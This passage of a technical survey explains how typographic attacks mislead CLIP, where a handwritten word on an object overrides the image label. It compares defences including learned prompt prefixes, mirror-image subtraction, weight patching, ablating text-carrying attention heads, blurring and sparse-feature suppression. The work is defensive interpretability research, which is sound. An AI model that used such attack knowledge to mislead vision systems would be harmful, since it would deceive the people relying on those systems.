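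In the four-axis example, the caption "apple" gives equal weight to looking like an apple and reading "apple", so it lies at 45 degrees to both of those axes. If a prefix turns every caption towards its object axis until the angle between the two is φ, the apple with the note has a cosine of 0.6 cos φ with "apple" and 0.8 sin φ with "iPod". "Apple" scores higher when tan φ is less than 0.75, or φ is below about 37 degrees. Turning the captions by a little over eight degrees is therefore enough to correct the answer, even though the picture's embedding still contains the word.

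Defense-Prefix thus gives clear evidence that object information survives in the embedding of an attacked picture. If the word had erased that information, changing the captions could not have recovered it. Azuma and Matsui did use labels to train the prefix, so the objection still partly applies. But a single vector has much less capacity to impose a separation than a 256 × 512 matrix, and the prefix also works for classes outside its training set. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, it left accuracy on car models at 57.47%, while "forget to spell" reduced it to 40.33%.

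The prefix also helped RegionCLIP, a model that finds objects in parts of a picture using an image encoder adapted from CLIP's. Azuma and Matsui added wrong words inside the objects' outlines and gave the model the correct outlines. On these pictures, the prefix raised RegionCLIP's score on a standard detection test from 25.0 to 41.0. It hardly changed the score on pictures without added words.

### Separating without labels

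MirrorCLIP, the method in *CLIP in Mirror*, offers a way to separate words from objects without any training by embedding both a picture and its mirror image. On the ten ordinary collections, the two embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.985. With words added to the pictures, the average fell to 0.823, because CLIP embeds words differently when they are mirrored.

Suppose a picture's embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a word part. Flipping the picture keeps the object part but replaces the word part with a nearly meaningless one. Subtracting the flipped embedding from the original should then cancel the object part and leave the word part.

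Wang and colleagues based their text features mainly on this subtraction, but kept the original values for entries whose sign changed when they flipped the picture. On photographed attacks, CLIP identified the written word in 72.51% of pictures using these features, compared with 36.38% using the ordinary embedding. Across all the attack sets, the same features identified objects with only 0.78% accuracy. MirrorCLIP chose its directions without labels, so this result is hard to explain as an artefact of training. The result suggests that a word's contribution to the embedding is at least roughly additive.

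The object results are weaker evidence about the embedding. MirrorCLIP's visual features raised average object accuracy on the attack sets from 37.56% to 54.38%, but using the flipped picture alone gave 55.97%. Most of the improvement comes from making the word illegible before the encoder sees it, rather than from separating the word from the object in the embedding.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues also supports the rotation argument. When they set to zero every entry whose sign changed after flipping, CLIP could still identify the written word for 23.18% of the photographed attacks, compared with 5.29% for the full visual features. So entries that keep their sign must also contain word information, which fits their view that any single entry may contain both kinds of information. The method also works poorly on words such as "mom" that look much the same in a mirror.

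### PAINT: changing the image encoder

PAINT, from *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, changes the image encoder itself. The researchers added wrong class names to pictures of scenes and fine-tuned the encoder to choose the right scene, while keeping the text encoder fixed. They then mixed the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

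Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others, and mixing in the original weights reduces this effect. The researchers chose α by measuring accuracy on both the new task and a task where CLIP already did well.

PAINT raised a ViT-L/14's accuracy on 110 photographed attacks by 41 percentage points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. None of the objects or words in those photographs were among the scene categories used for fine-tuning, so the encoder had learned something more general than how to ignore particular words. In this test, the model chose between only two labels, the object and the word on the note.

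Azuma and Matsui compared PAINT with the other methods on a ViT-B/32, using a full list of labels. For PAINT, they fine-tuned the model on ImageNet-100 with added words and set α to 0.35. The table gives object accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Ten ordinary collections | Same, with added words | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.55 | 34.59 | 43.27 | 50.00 | 47.20 |
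| Forget to spell | 49.50 | 37.44 | 77.78 | 55.45 | 57.60 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 71.93 | 63.64 | 58.00 |
| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 53.22 | 58.18 | 53.60 |

PAINT did best on computer lettering like that in its training pictures, but its gains on photographs were modest. On the photographs from its own paper, it gained eight points, far fewer than the 41 originally reported. The smaller model probably explains part of this gap, since the PAINT researchers found larger models easier to patch, and differences in training pictures and labels may explain some of the rest. "Forget to spell" gained 34.5 points on the photographs from its own paper but only 5 to 10 on the other two sets, so the rise from 49.4% to 77.2% makes the method look more effective than it is.

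PAINT's success gives little evidence about whether the original embedding separates words from objects. The fine-tuned encoder might carry less information about the letters to its output, or it might move that information into directions that don't affect the embedding's similarity to captions. Training a probe to read the written word from the patched embeddings could help distinguish these possibilities.

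*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) draws a related distinction between what a model could learn to use through fine-tuning and what it already uses. PAINT shows that CLIP can learn to give words less influence. Defense-Prefix and the projections show that the unmodified embedding contains enough information to name the object. None of these methods identifies which parts of the encoder put the word into the embedding. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) points out this limitation for the projections.

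## Attention heads that pass written words to the image embedding

Projections and prefixes work on an image embedding that already contains the written word. To find out how the word gets there, researchers have looked for the attention heads that bring it from the image patches that show the note to the class token.

### The embedding as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out how much each head adds to the embedding. (This was before their study of second-order effects, which applied a similar idea to neurons.) The class token's final state is its starting state plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks add to it, so you can apply the final projection *P* to each addition separately:

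$$x = P z_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + \sum_{l} P m_l, \qquad c_{l,h} = \sum_{i} a_{l,h,i}\, P\, W_{l,h}\, z_{l,i}$$

Here *z*₀ is the class token's starting state, *m* is what the MLP block in layer *l* adds to it, and *c* is the contribution of head *h* in layer *l*. Within a head, *a* is the weight with which the class token copies from token *i*, *z* is that token's state when it enters the layer, and *W* is the matrix by which the head transforms what it copies. (The encoder also normalises the tokens. Gandelsman and his co-authors measure the final rescaling for each image and include it in *P*.)

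Each contribution is an arrow in the same space as the captions, so you can ask what it does to a particular answer. For an apple with a note on it, a head's effect on the lead of "iPod" over "apple" is

$$c_{l,h} \cdot (w_{\text{iPod}} - w_{\text{apple}})$$

Summing this quantity over all the terms and dividing by the length of *x* gives the difference between the two cosines. If the difference is 0.03 and one head contributes 0.02, that head accounts for two thirds of it.

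The sum counts only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may gather the letters of a word into one patch, from which a later head copies them to the class token. The sum then attributes the whole contribution to the later head. A head can also change the class token and so affect where later heads attend, which the sum also omits.

To see which direct contributions matter, the researchers replaced them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, a procedure called mean ablation. This removes the differences between images but keeps whatever a component adds to every image, which replacing the contributions with zeros would also remove. Mean-ablating the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks lowered a ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the early attention layers also did little damage. Only the last four attention layers had a large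 direct effect, leaving 64 heads to search in ViT-L.

### Describing a head with captions

To describe what a head contributes, the researchers wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with the head's contributions *c*₁ to *c*ₖ for a set of images and a pool of candidate captions with embeddings *r*. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take the dot product of every caption with every contribution, and choose the caption whose dot products vary most from image to image.
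2. Remove the part of each contribution that lies along the chosen caption:

$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{c_k \cdot r}{|r|^2}\, r$$

3. Remove the same direction from the remaining captions, so that the next choice adds something new.

The algorithm looks for variation because a head that adds the same vector to every picture's embedding doesn't help to tell pictures apart. It chooses captions greedily, taking the best one at each step and never revising earlier choices, so it may miss a better combination.

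The captions came from a pool of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. To check them, the researchers kept only the part of each of the 64 late heads' contributions that its 60 chosen captions could express, and replaced everything else with its average. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. The generated sentences did better than common English words or random directions, however many were chosen.

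For some heads, the top captions had an obvious theme:

| Head in ViT-L/14 | Theme | Examples of its top captions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Places | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | photos with the letters V, F and D |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | charcoal grey; sepia; white backdrop |
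| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | six subjects; four people; the number 3 |

The top five captions for head 8 in layer 22 are all about single letters, which makes it the clearest candidate for a head that passes on rendered text. But this pattern depends partly on which captions were available. After looking at the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, including letters, so the pool contained plenty of letter captions. A caption about the letter V also doesn't show whether the head conveys the specific letter, a whole word, or only the presence of writing.

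Other heads have letter captions too. They are the top two captions for head 11 in layer 23, followed by "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin". Three heads in layers 20 and 21 each have one letter caption among unrelated ones. The counting head is ambiguous for a different reason, because its captions cover both groups of people and numbers, and a number can appear in the picture as a written digit.

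Many of the 64 heads have no clear theme. The researchers suggest that some may have no single role, that the pool may lack the right captions, or that some may make sense only in combination. Bu and Gandelsman add that CLIP has far fewer heads than concepts, so each head has to handle several. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) still uses the same decomposition, but works out what heads do from their weights, without running any images through the model.

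### Removing the heads that carry the background

Captions can suggest a head's role, but testing it requires an intervention. Gandelsman and his co-authors used Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird. The researchers used the captions to pick out heads that seemed to represent places or backgrounds, then mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. For comparison, they ablated ten heads chosen at random, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

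The table gives accuracy in per cent for whichever combination of bird and background the model handled worst.

| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads, best of five | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

For ViT-L/14, ablating the location heads raised accuracy on landbirds over water from 47.7% to 72.9% and on waterbirds over land from 66.2% to 77.8%. Accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings changed by no more than a point. These results suggest that the heads carry information about the background and little about the bird. Ablating random heads raised accuracy on landbirds over water by ten points, compared with 25 for the location heads. This is a demanding comparison, since the table reports only the best of five random attempts. In ViT-B/16, the advantage of ablating location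 heads over random ones was only about five points.

The study didn't include typographic attacks, so it leaves open whether ablating the letter head would make CLIP name the apple. It does provide a plan for testing this, which is to find the heads that carry the misleading cue, remove them and check whether CLIP then names the object. Hufe and colleagues followed this plan for rendered text with Dyslexify, a method they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

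### When the word reaches the class token

Before choosing any heads, Hufe and colleagues tested at which layers the class token contains the written word. They ran five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, on the ImageNet-100 pictures with a wrong class name added. At every layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the added word.

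The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did badly through the first half of the layers and then improved sharply, reaching over 99% accuracy at the final layer. The pattern held in all five models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

Linear probes before and after each block showed that attention layers generally made both the object and the word easier to predict, while MLP blocks tended to make them harder to predict. The architecture partly explains this, because MLP blocks can't move information from the patches to the class token, though they could have made the information already there easier for a probe to use.

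Hufe and colleagues also counted how many perpendicular directions they needed to account for 95% of the variation in the class token. In ViT-B, this number tended to rise after attention layers and fall after MLP blocks, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. They suggest that the MLP blocks compress or discard information. But near the end of the model, the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 11 raised the number, and the attention in layer 11 lowered it sharply.

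The sharp improvement shows when the word reaches the class token, but the patches may have contained it earlier. For objects, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that linear probes on the middle layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 predicted an image's class better from ordinary patch tokens than from the class token. The class token did better only in the final layers. Hufe and colleagues trained their probes only on the class token, so their results don't show when the patches first distinguish one word from another.

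### Scoring heads by where they look

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues defined a typographic attention score. It is the share of a head's attention to patches that falls on patches with rendered text, averaged over a set of images *D*:

$$T_h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{I \in D} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}(I)} a_{h,i}(I)}{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_{h,i}(I)}$$

(Their formula sums the shares over the images instead of averaging them, which gives the same ranking.) The weights *a* are the weights with which the class token copies from each patch, excluding its weight on itself. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.5 on the class token, 0.3 on the patches with text and 0.2 on all the others. Its score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. A head that puts 0.9 on the class token, 0.06 on the text and 0.04 on the rest also scores 0.6, although it copies much less from the text.

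They measured the score on 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little text, after adding words at the bottom centre of each. They counted attention to the two lowest rows of patches as attention to text. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, two rows are a seventh of the picture, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.14.

Most heads showed no preference for this region, but a few had scores more than two standard deviations above the average. In ViT-B, these heads were all in the second half of the layers, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise sharply only after the first of them. In the larger models, high scores also coincided with rising probe accuracy.

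A high score only suggests what a head does. Because the words were always in the same place, a head that favours the bottom of a picture would score well too. Scoring the same photographs without words would have revealed such heads. The score also doesn't show what a head copies from the patches it attends to, which might be the colour of the letters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* adds that searching by attention weights becomes noisier as models get deeper. Hufe and colleagues therefore used the score only to decide the order in which to test the heads.

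### The greedy search

Researchers call a set of components that together perform some function a circuit. Dyslexify builds one by going through the heads from the highest score to the lowest:

1. Ablate the next head together with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures and on the same pictures with added words.
2. If accuracy on the pictures with words doesn't rise, restore the head and go on to the next. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
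3. If accuracy on the ordinary pictures is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, stop without adding the head. Otherwise, add it to the circuit.

Ablating a head here means setting to zero what it adds to the class token, but not what it adds to the patches. This is a broader intervention than mean-ablating the head's direct contribution, because all later layers then use the altered class token.

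The difference matters for ViT-B because its highest-scoring head, head 5 in layer 6, comes before the last four attention layers, which have almost all the direct effect on ImageNet accuracy. If the same is true for written words, this head must affect the embedding mainly through later layers. For example, it might change the class token so that later heads attend to the note. Neither paper tests this.

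The resulting circuits are small. Hufe and colleagues report 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B (5.6%), 29 of 288 in ViT-L (10.1%), and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG (4.5%). The ViT-L total assumes 12 heads in each of 24 layers, but the captions that Gandelsman and his co-authors published for ViT-L cover 16 heads per layer, or 384 in all. Either the total is wrong or the search left out a quarter of the heads. With 384 heads, the circuit's share would be 7.6%. The totals for the larger models also correspond to 12 heads per layer.

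These counts don't measure how many heads in CLIP handle text. The search could have added more heads with a tolerance of two points instead of one. It also tests heads one at a time in a fixed order, so it skips a head that would help only after another head further down the list is removed. A head that passes on words without attending much to their patches, perhaps because an earlier layer has copied the words elsewhere, may never be tested.

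### Where these heads look when there is no text

An attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head that specialises in text still has to attend to something when a picture contains no text. In many transformers, this attention goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by this mismatch. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), what heads copy from a sink is close to zero, so attention to it has almost no effect.

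Hufe and colleagues found something similar in head 5 of layer 6. They measured how much of the class token's attention in this head went to patches rather than to itself. The share for patches was consistently higher when the pictures had added words. On the original ImageNet-100 pictures, the share clustered around a low value and a high value. They found watermarks, copyright tags and other text in the pictures in the high cluster.

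This single number could also separate pictures with added words from the originals. Given one of each, it was higher for the picture with added words 88.7% of the time. A linear classifier trained for the same task made no mistakes, but it had learned to recognise the style of the added words, so it classified many originals with real lettering as free of text. The head's attention responded to lettering in general, which makes its 88.7% more informative. Some of its apparent errors were originals that already contained text.

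Hufe and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the head uses the class token as a sink and attends to the patches when the image contains text. This departs from the usual meaning of "sink", which *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines as a position that attracts attention from many tokens. Hufe and colleagues looked only at the class token's attention to itself. A sink should also contribute little, but they didn't measure this for the head. The earlier decomposition gives some general support for a small contribution, since averaging everything that attention layers in ViT-L/14 copied directly from the class token to itself lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.38%.

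### Turning the heads up and down

If these heads pass words to the class token, it should be possible to strengthen or weaken an attack by changing how much they take from the patches. Hufe and colleagues set the class token's weight for itself to a fixed value α in every head of the circuit. They then rescaled the weights for the patches to add up to 1 − α. A head's output to the class token becomes

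$$\alpha\, W z_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}\, W z_i$$

The proportions among the patches stay the same. If 60% of a head's patch attention falls on the note, the note's total weight is 0.6(1 − α). That is 0.48 when α is 0.2 and 0.06 when α is 0.9.

The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on ImageNet-100 with added words, and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the object and to the word. Higher values weakened the attacks and lower values strengthened them. (One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round. It contradicts both the main text and the equation, since a higher α leaves less attention for the patches.)

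The effect works in both directions, which is good evidence that the heads carry the written word. Ablation alone is weaker evidence, because switching off part of a network can change its answers simply by disturbing it. Random damage would be unlikely to make the model follow the word more closely. However, the test scales down everything the heads copy from the patches, including any information about the object. Reducing only the weights for the patches with text would have isolated the word more precisely.

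### Gains on attacked pictures and losses in reading

Ablating the eight heads in ViT-B raised its object accuracy on ImageNet-100 with added words by 19.90 points, to 66.84%. The search for these heads used the training half of this collection, so the photographs of real notes are a better test. Each table cell gives percentage accuracy before and after ablation. The last two rows use IIIT5K, a collection of pictures cropped to single words. The model must choose the right word for each picture from a list of 50 or 1,000.

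| Test set | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 61.0 → 72.9 |
| Disentangling | 53.9 → 85.0 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 48.3 → 68.3 |
| PAINT photographs | 58.2 → 72.7 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 49.1 → 70.9 | 55.5 → 71.8 | 47.3 → 69.1 |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 74.4 → 75.0 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 |
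| Reading, 50 words | 55.5 → 25.0 | 65.8 → 35.5 | 63.5 → 51.3 | 65.1 → 51.4 | 74.8 → 54.5 |
| Reading, 1,000 words | 29.2 → 11.4 | 35.8 → 15.3 | 35.0 → 26.4 | 37.3 → 27.3 | 45.1 → 29.4 |

Every model improved on all three sets of photographs. The search used pictures with three computer fonts and no handwritten notes, so the heads it found must respond to more than those fonts. The gains on Disentangling range from 9 to 31 points, partly because it has few photographs. On ViT-L, the method did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three sets and much worse on Disentangling.

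The small losses on clean ImageNet-100 pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search stopped whenever the loss reached one point. In more informative tests on other collections, ViT-L lost 1.74 points on aircraft models and 1.17 on dishes of food, and the other four models lost less than a point on each. The heads therefore contribute little to recognising most objects.

The loss in reading accuracy was much larger. With the 50-word list, ViT-B's accuracy fell by 30.50 points to 25.03%. The IIIT5K pictures contain only a word, with no object competing for the label, so the heads must have helped the model to identify words. This rules out the possibility that removing the heads produced the gains by making objects stand out more without affecting the words.

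These heads can't be the only route. ViT-B still identified 25% of words correctly from a list of 50, compared with 2% for guessing. With 1,000 words to choose from, it scored 11.4%, more than 100 times the rate of guessing. A larger loss in reading also didn't come with a larger gain in robustness. ViT-B lost 31 points on the 50-word list and ViT-H lost 12, yet they gained about the same on ImageNet-100 with added words.

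Hufe and colleagues didn't report what happens when they ablate the same number of random heads, a comparison that later studies of such heads include. Ablating random heads had produced a noticeable gain on Waterbirds, so some of the improvement here could also come from ablating heads regardless of which ones are chosen. The loss in reading and the test with α make it unlikely that this effect explains most of the improvement.

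### Blurring the text instead

A simpler defence is to find the text in a picture and make it illegible before the picture reaches CLIP. Hufe and colleagues did this by running a text-detection program and strongly blurring each region it found. The table compares object accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet-100 images with added words.

| Treatment | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
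| None | 46.94 | 51.90 | 54.08 | 46.70 | 61.90 |
| Heads ablated | 66.84 | 72.22 | 75.34 | 68.76 | 78.64 |
| Text blurred | 68.52 | 75.12 | 79.98 | 79.56 | 80.84 |
| Both | 67.86 | 74.30 | 80.00 | 78.48 | 80.52 |

Blurring worked better than ablation for every model, and it changed accuracy on clean pictures by less than 0.3 points. In these tests, it is the better choice for anyone who only wants protection from computer lettering. But it requires running the detector on every picture, while ablation changes the model once. Hufe and colleagues defend ablation mainly for what it reveals about the encoder.

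The blurred pictures also give a rough estimate of how much of the attack the circuit accounts for. With the text blurred, ViT-B was about six points less accurate than on clean pictures, probably because the words and the blur cover parts of the object and the detector misses some text. Ablating heads can't restore the covered parts. ViT-B with its eight heads ablated came within 1.7 points of the blurred result, so those heads seem to account for most of the word's influence. In ViT-g the gap was 10.8 points, so a good deal of the word's influence must reach the embedding in some other way.

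Once the text was illegible, removing the heads left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to about one percentage point. If removing the heads improved object recognition in general, it should have raised accuracy here too.

### Passing a word on and recognising it

The experiments show that a small set of heads passes information about rendered text to the class token and that this information affects CLIP's answer, but they don't rule out other functions for these heads. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL, a chat model, the heads best at reading text attend to a subtitle when the prompt asks for the text, but to animals and objects with other prompts. CLIP's image encoder has no prompt to switch its task, but its heads that attend to writing may still have other uses in images without text.

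The experiments also do not show where CLIP recognises the letters. A head in the circuit might copy a word that earlier layers have put together in the patches, or it might copy the shapes of separate letters, which later MLP blocks combine into a word in the class token. In both cases, the word probe would improve at the same layer, and ablating the head would harm reading.

The second possibility, in its simplest form, is less plausible because of how a head works. A head adds up what it copies from the patches, and a sum is the same in any order. If each patch contained only the shape of its own letter, "stop" and "spot" would produce the same total. For the totals to differ, the patches must also contain information about where their letters are or which letters are next to them. Tokens contain their position in the picture from the start, but the word can appear anywhere, so the encoder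 would still have to compute the order of the letters from those positions. It plausibly does some of this among the patches, before the heads in the circuit copy anything.

Another intervention helps locate the word at an earlier stage. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied patch tokens with unusually large values, which normally appear in plain areas such as a uniform background. These tokens lose the details of their own patch and act as attention sinks. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they appear after the MLP block in layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons there consistently drive them. Jiang and colleagues could make the large values appear at patches of their choice by changing where such neurons fire.

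They applied this to an OpenAI model and the RTA-100 photographs. They used a text-detection program to locate the writing, then moved the large values to the patches containing it, which overwrote what those tokens contained. The attack success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as the 7.6% reached by painting over the text in the photographs.

Overwriting the word's patches worked as well as removing the text from the photograph, so nearly all of the word's influence must still have depended on those patches. If the word had already reached the class token or spread to other patches, overwriting its own patches should not have removed its influence. This agrees with the late arrival that Hufe and colleagues saw in their probes, although the models differ and the depths may not match exactly. The result doesn't show whether the patches contained a recognised word or only its strokes,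 since overwriting them would remove either.

Linear probes on the note's patches could help settle this. If a probe could identify the whole word from a single patch at some layer, earlier heads must have combined information about the letters in that patch. A stronger test would be to replace the states of those patches at a chosen layer with those from a picture of another word, and check which word CLIP's prediction then matches.

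Dyslexify stops the heads from writing to the class token but doesn't remove the words from the patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues point out that chat models such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, so a language model may still be able to read the note even when it no longer affects CLIP's own answer.

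## Sparse features inside the heads: script detectors and object detectors

The attention score that Hufe and colleagues used shows which patches a head copies from but not what it copies. To find that out, other researchers have broken the heads' output into many simpler features and looked at which images activate each one.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron can respond to things as different as waste containers and necklaces. One possible reason is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate such features. It takes one of the model's internal vectors, *x*, and computes

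$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list *z* has one entry per feature, and usually has many more entries than *x*. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and the results are the features' activations. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction in the model's own space. The autoencoder rebuilds *x* by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activation. Training minimises

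$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared term penalises errors in the copy. The sum penalises total activation, which pushes most entries to zero, so each vector has to be rebuilt from a few features. A larger λ means fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Top-K autoencoders instead keep the *K* largest activations and set the rest to zero, so they don't need the penalty.

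A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to predict an MLP block's output from its input:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A transcoder approximates a step of the computation, while an autoencoder describes a vector, so a transcoder makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation, which depends on the input, times the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, which are both fixed. In a blind comparison on a language model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an autoencoder.

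The features in such a dictionary depend partly on the training run that produced it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 transcoders for language models and found that many features closely matched a single MLP neuron. The other features varied more between training runs. A striking feature from one dictionary is therefore weaker evidence about the model than a pattern that reappears when the dictionary is retrained.

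### Steering CLIP with sparse features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer of a ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder describes a token's 768 numbers with a dictionary of 49,152 features. Patch tokens typically had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for tokens in the language model GPT-2. The active features are a small part of the dictionary, but not many fewer than the original 768 numbers.

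To test whether a feature can control CLIP's answer, they set its activation to a high value at every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities for a 5,000-word vocabulary changed. Their steerability score squares the change for each word, averages it over images, and sums over the words. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

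In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1 for steerability. About 100 of them could push all the probability to a single word. One feature did this for "dragon", while another raised the probability of a group of words related to helicopters. A similar proportion of the ordinary entries in the residual stream were steerable, but there are 64 times as many features as entries. Using a quarter of each, Joseph and colleagues could reach about 550 words by steering features and about 50 by steering entries. The advantage comes from the larger number of features, since each entry reached more words on average than each feature.

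For typographic attacks, they added words to ImageNet-100 pictures and looked for features in the last layer that were much more active with the words than without. They then included features with similar directions, for a total of 495, or 1% of the dictionary. Setting these to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The table gives object accuracy (%) on photographed attacks.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | Disentangling |
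|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| 495 features set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Removing the features worked about as well as adding a learned word to the captions. Joseph and colleagues claim a new best result on the PAINT photographs, but there are only 110 of them, so one percentage point is about one picture. Their undefended encoder scores 66% on RTA-100, while Azuma and Matsui measured 47.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the two studies probably used different weights or labels.

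Features in the last layer's residual stream can show that a token contains information about text, but not which head put it there.

### How much each patch contributes to a feature

Two 2026 papers by the same group look for features in the output of individual heads. The earlier one, which Liu and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV, uses random directions as stand-ins for features. A later preprint, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, learns the features with a transcoder. Both papers use the same method to measure how much each patch contributes to a feature.

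Within a head, each token *j* has a value vector *v*ⱼ, which is what the head would copy from it. The class token receives the weighted sum *o* of these vectors, with attention weights *a*ⱼ. Now choose a direction *u* that stands for a feature. Write *V*ⱼ for the dot product of *v*ⱼ with *u*. The strength of the feature in the head's output is

$$F = o \cdot u = \sum_j a_j V_j$$

The weights come from a softmax over raw scores *s*ⱼ. Raising one score increases that token's weight and lowers all the others, because the weights must add up to one. In symbols, the derivative of *a*ⱼ with respect to *s*ⱼ is *a*ⱼ(1 − *a*ⱼ), and the derivative of any other weight *a*ₖ is −*a*ⱼ*a*ₖ. The effect on the feature is therefore

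$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)V_j - \sum_{k \neq j} a_j a_k V_k = a_j\,(V_j - F)$$

A patch's score is its attention weight times the difference between its value and the head's weighted average. A patch scores high only if the head attends to it and it contains more of the feature than that average.

In an invented example of a head with three tokens, the class token has weight 0.5 and value 0, a note has weight 0.3 and value 4, and an apple has weight 0.2 and value 1. The weighted average *F* is 1.4. The attributions are 0.5 × (0 − 1.4) = −0.70 for the class token, 0.3 × (4 − 1.4) = 0.78 for the note and 0.2 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.08 for the apple. The class token gets the most attention, but only the note has a positive attribution.

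The attributions always add up to zero, since raising every score equally leaves the weights unchanged. As a result, if a head put all its attention on a single patch, that patch's attribution would be zero even though it alone determined the average.

To get a text attribution score, the researchers place a word in a strip along a randomly chosen edge of each picture, so they know which patches contain text. For a set of patches *M*, they average the positive attributions, and then compare the text patches with the rest:

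$$A_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \max\big(0,\; a_j(V_j - F)\big), \qquad T = \frac{A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{other}}}$$

Neither set includes the class token. *T* lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means no preference. A head's score is the average of *T* over its features and over the pictures. Because the text can be at any edge, a head can't score well just by favouring the bottom of the picture, as it could with the attention score in Dyslexify. It could still score well by favouring edges.

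### Random directions instead of learned features

Liu and colleagues skip the training of a dictionary by drawing directions at random. They compare this to a lottery. If each direction has a probability *p* of separating some feature cleanly from everything else in the head, then at least one of *K* directions does so with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If *p* were 1%, 299 directions would give a 95% chance of at least one success. They argue that *p* is higher inside a head than in the whole residual stream because fewer unrelated features interfere there. A head in a base-size encoder works with 64 numbers, compared with 768 for the residual stream. They draw 16 directions for each of those 64 numbers, or 1,024 per head.

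But the head's score is an average over all the directions, including the ones that separate nothing. For a random *u*, the average positive attribution of a patch is proportional to

$$a_j\,|v_j - o|$$

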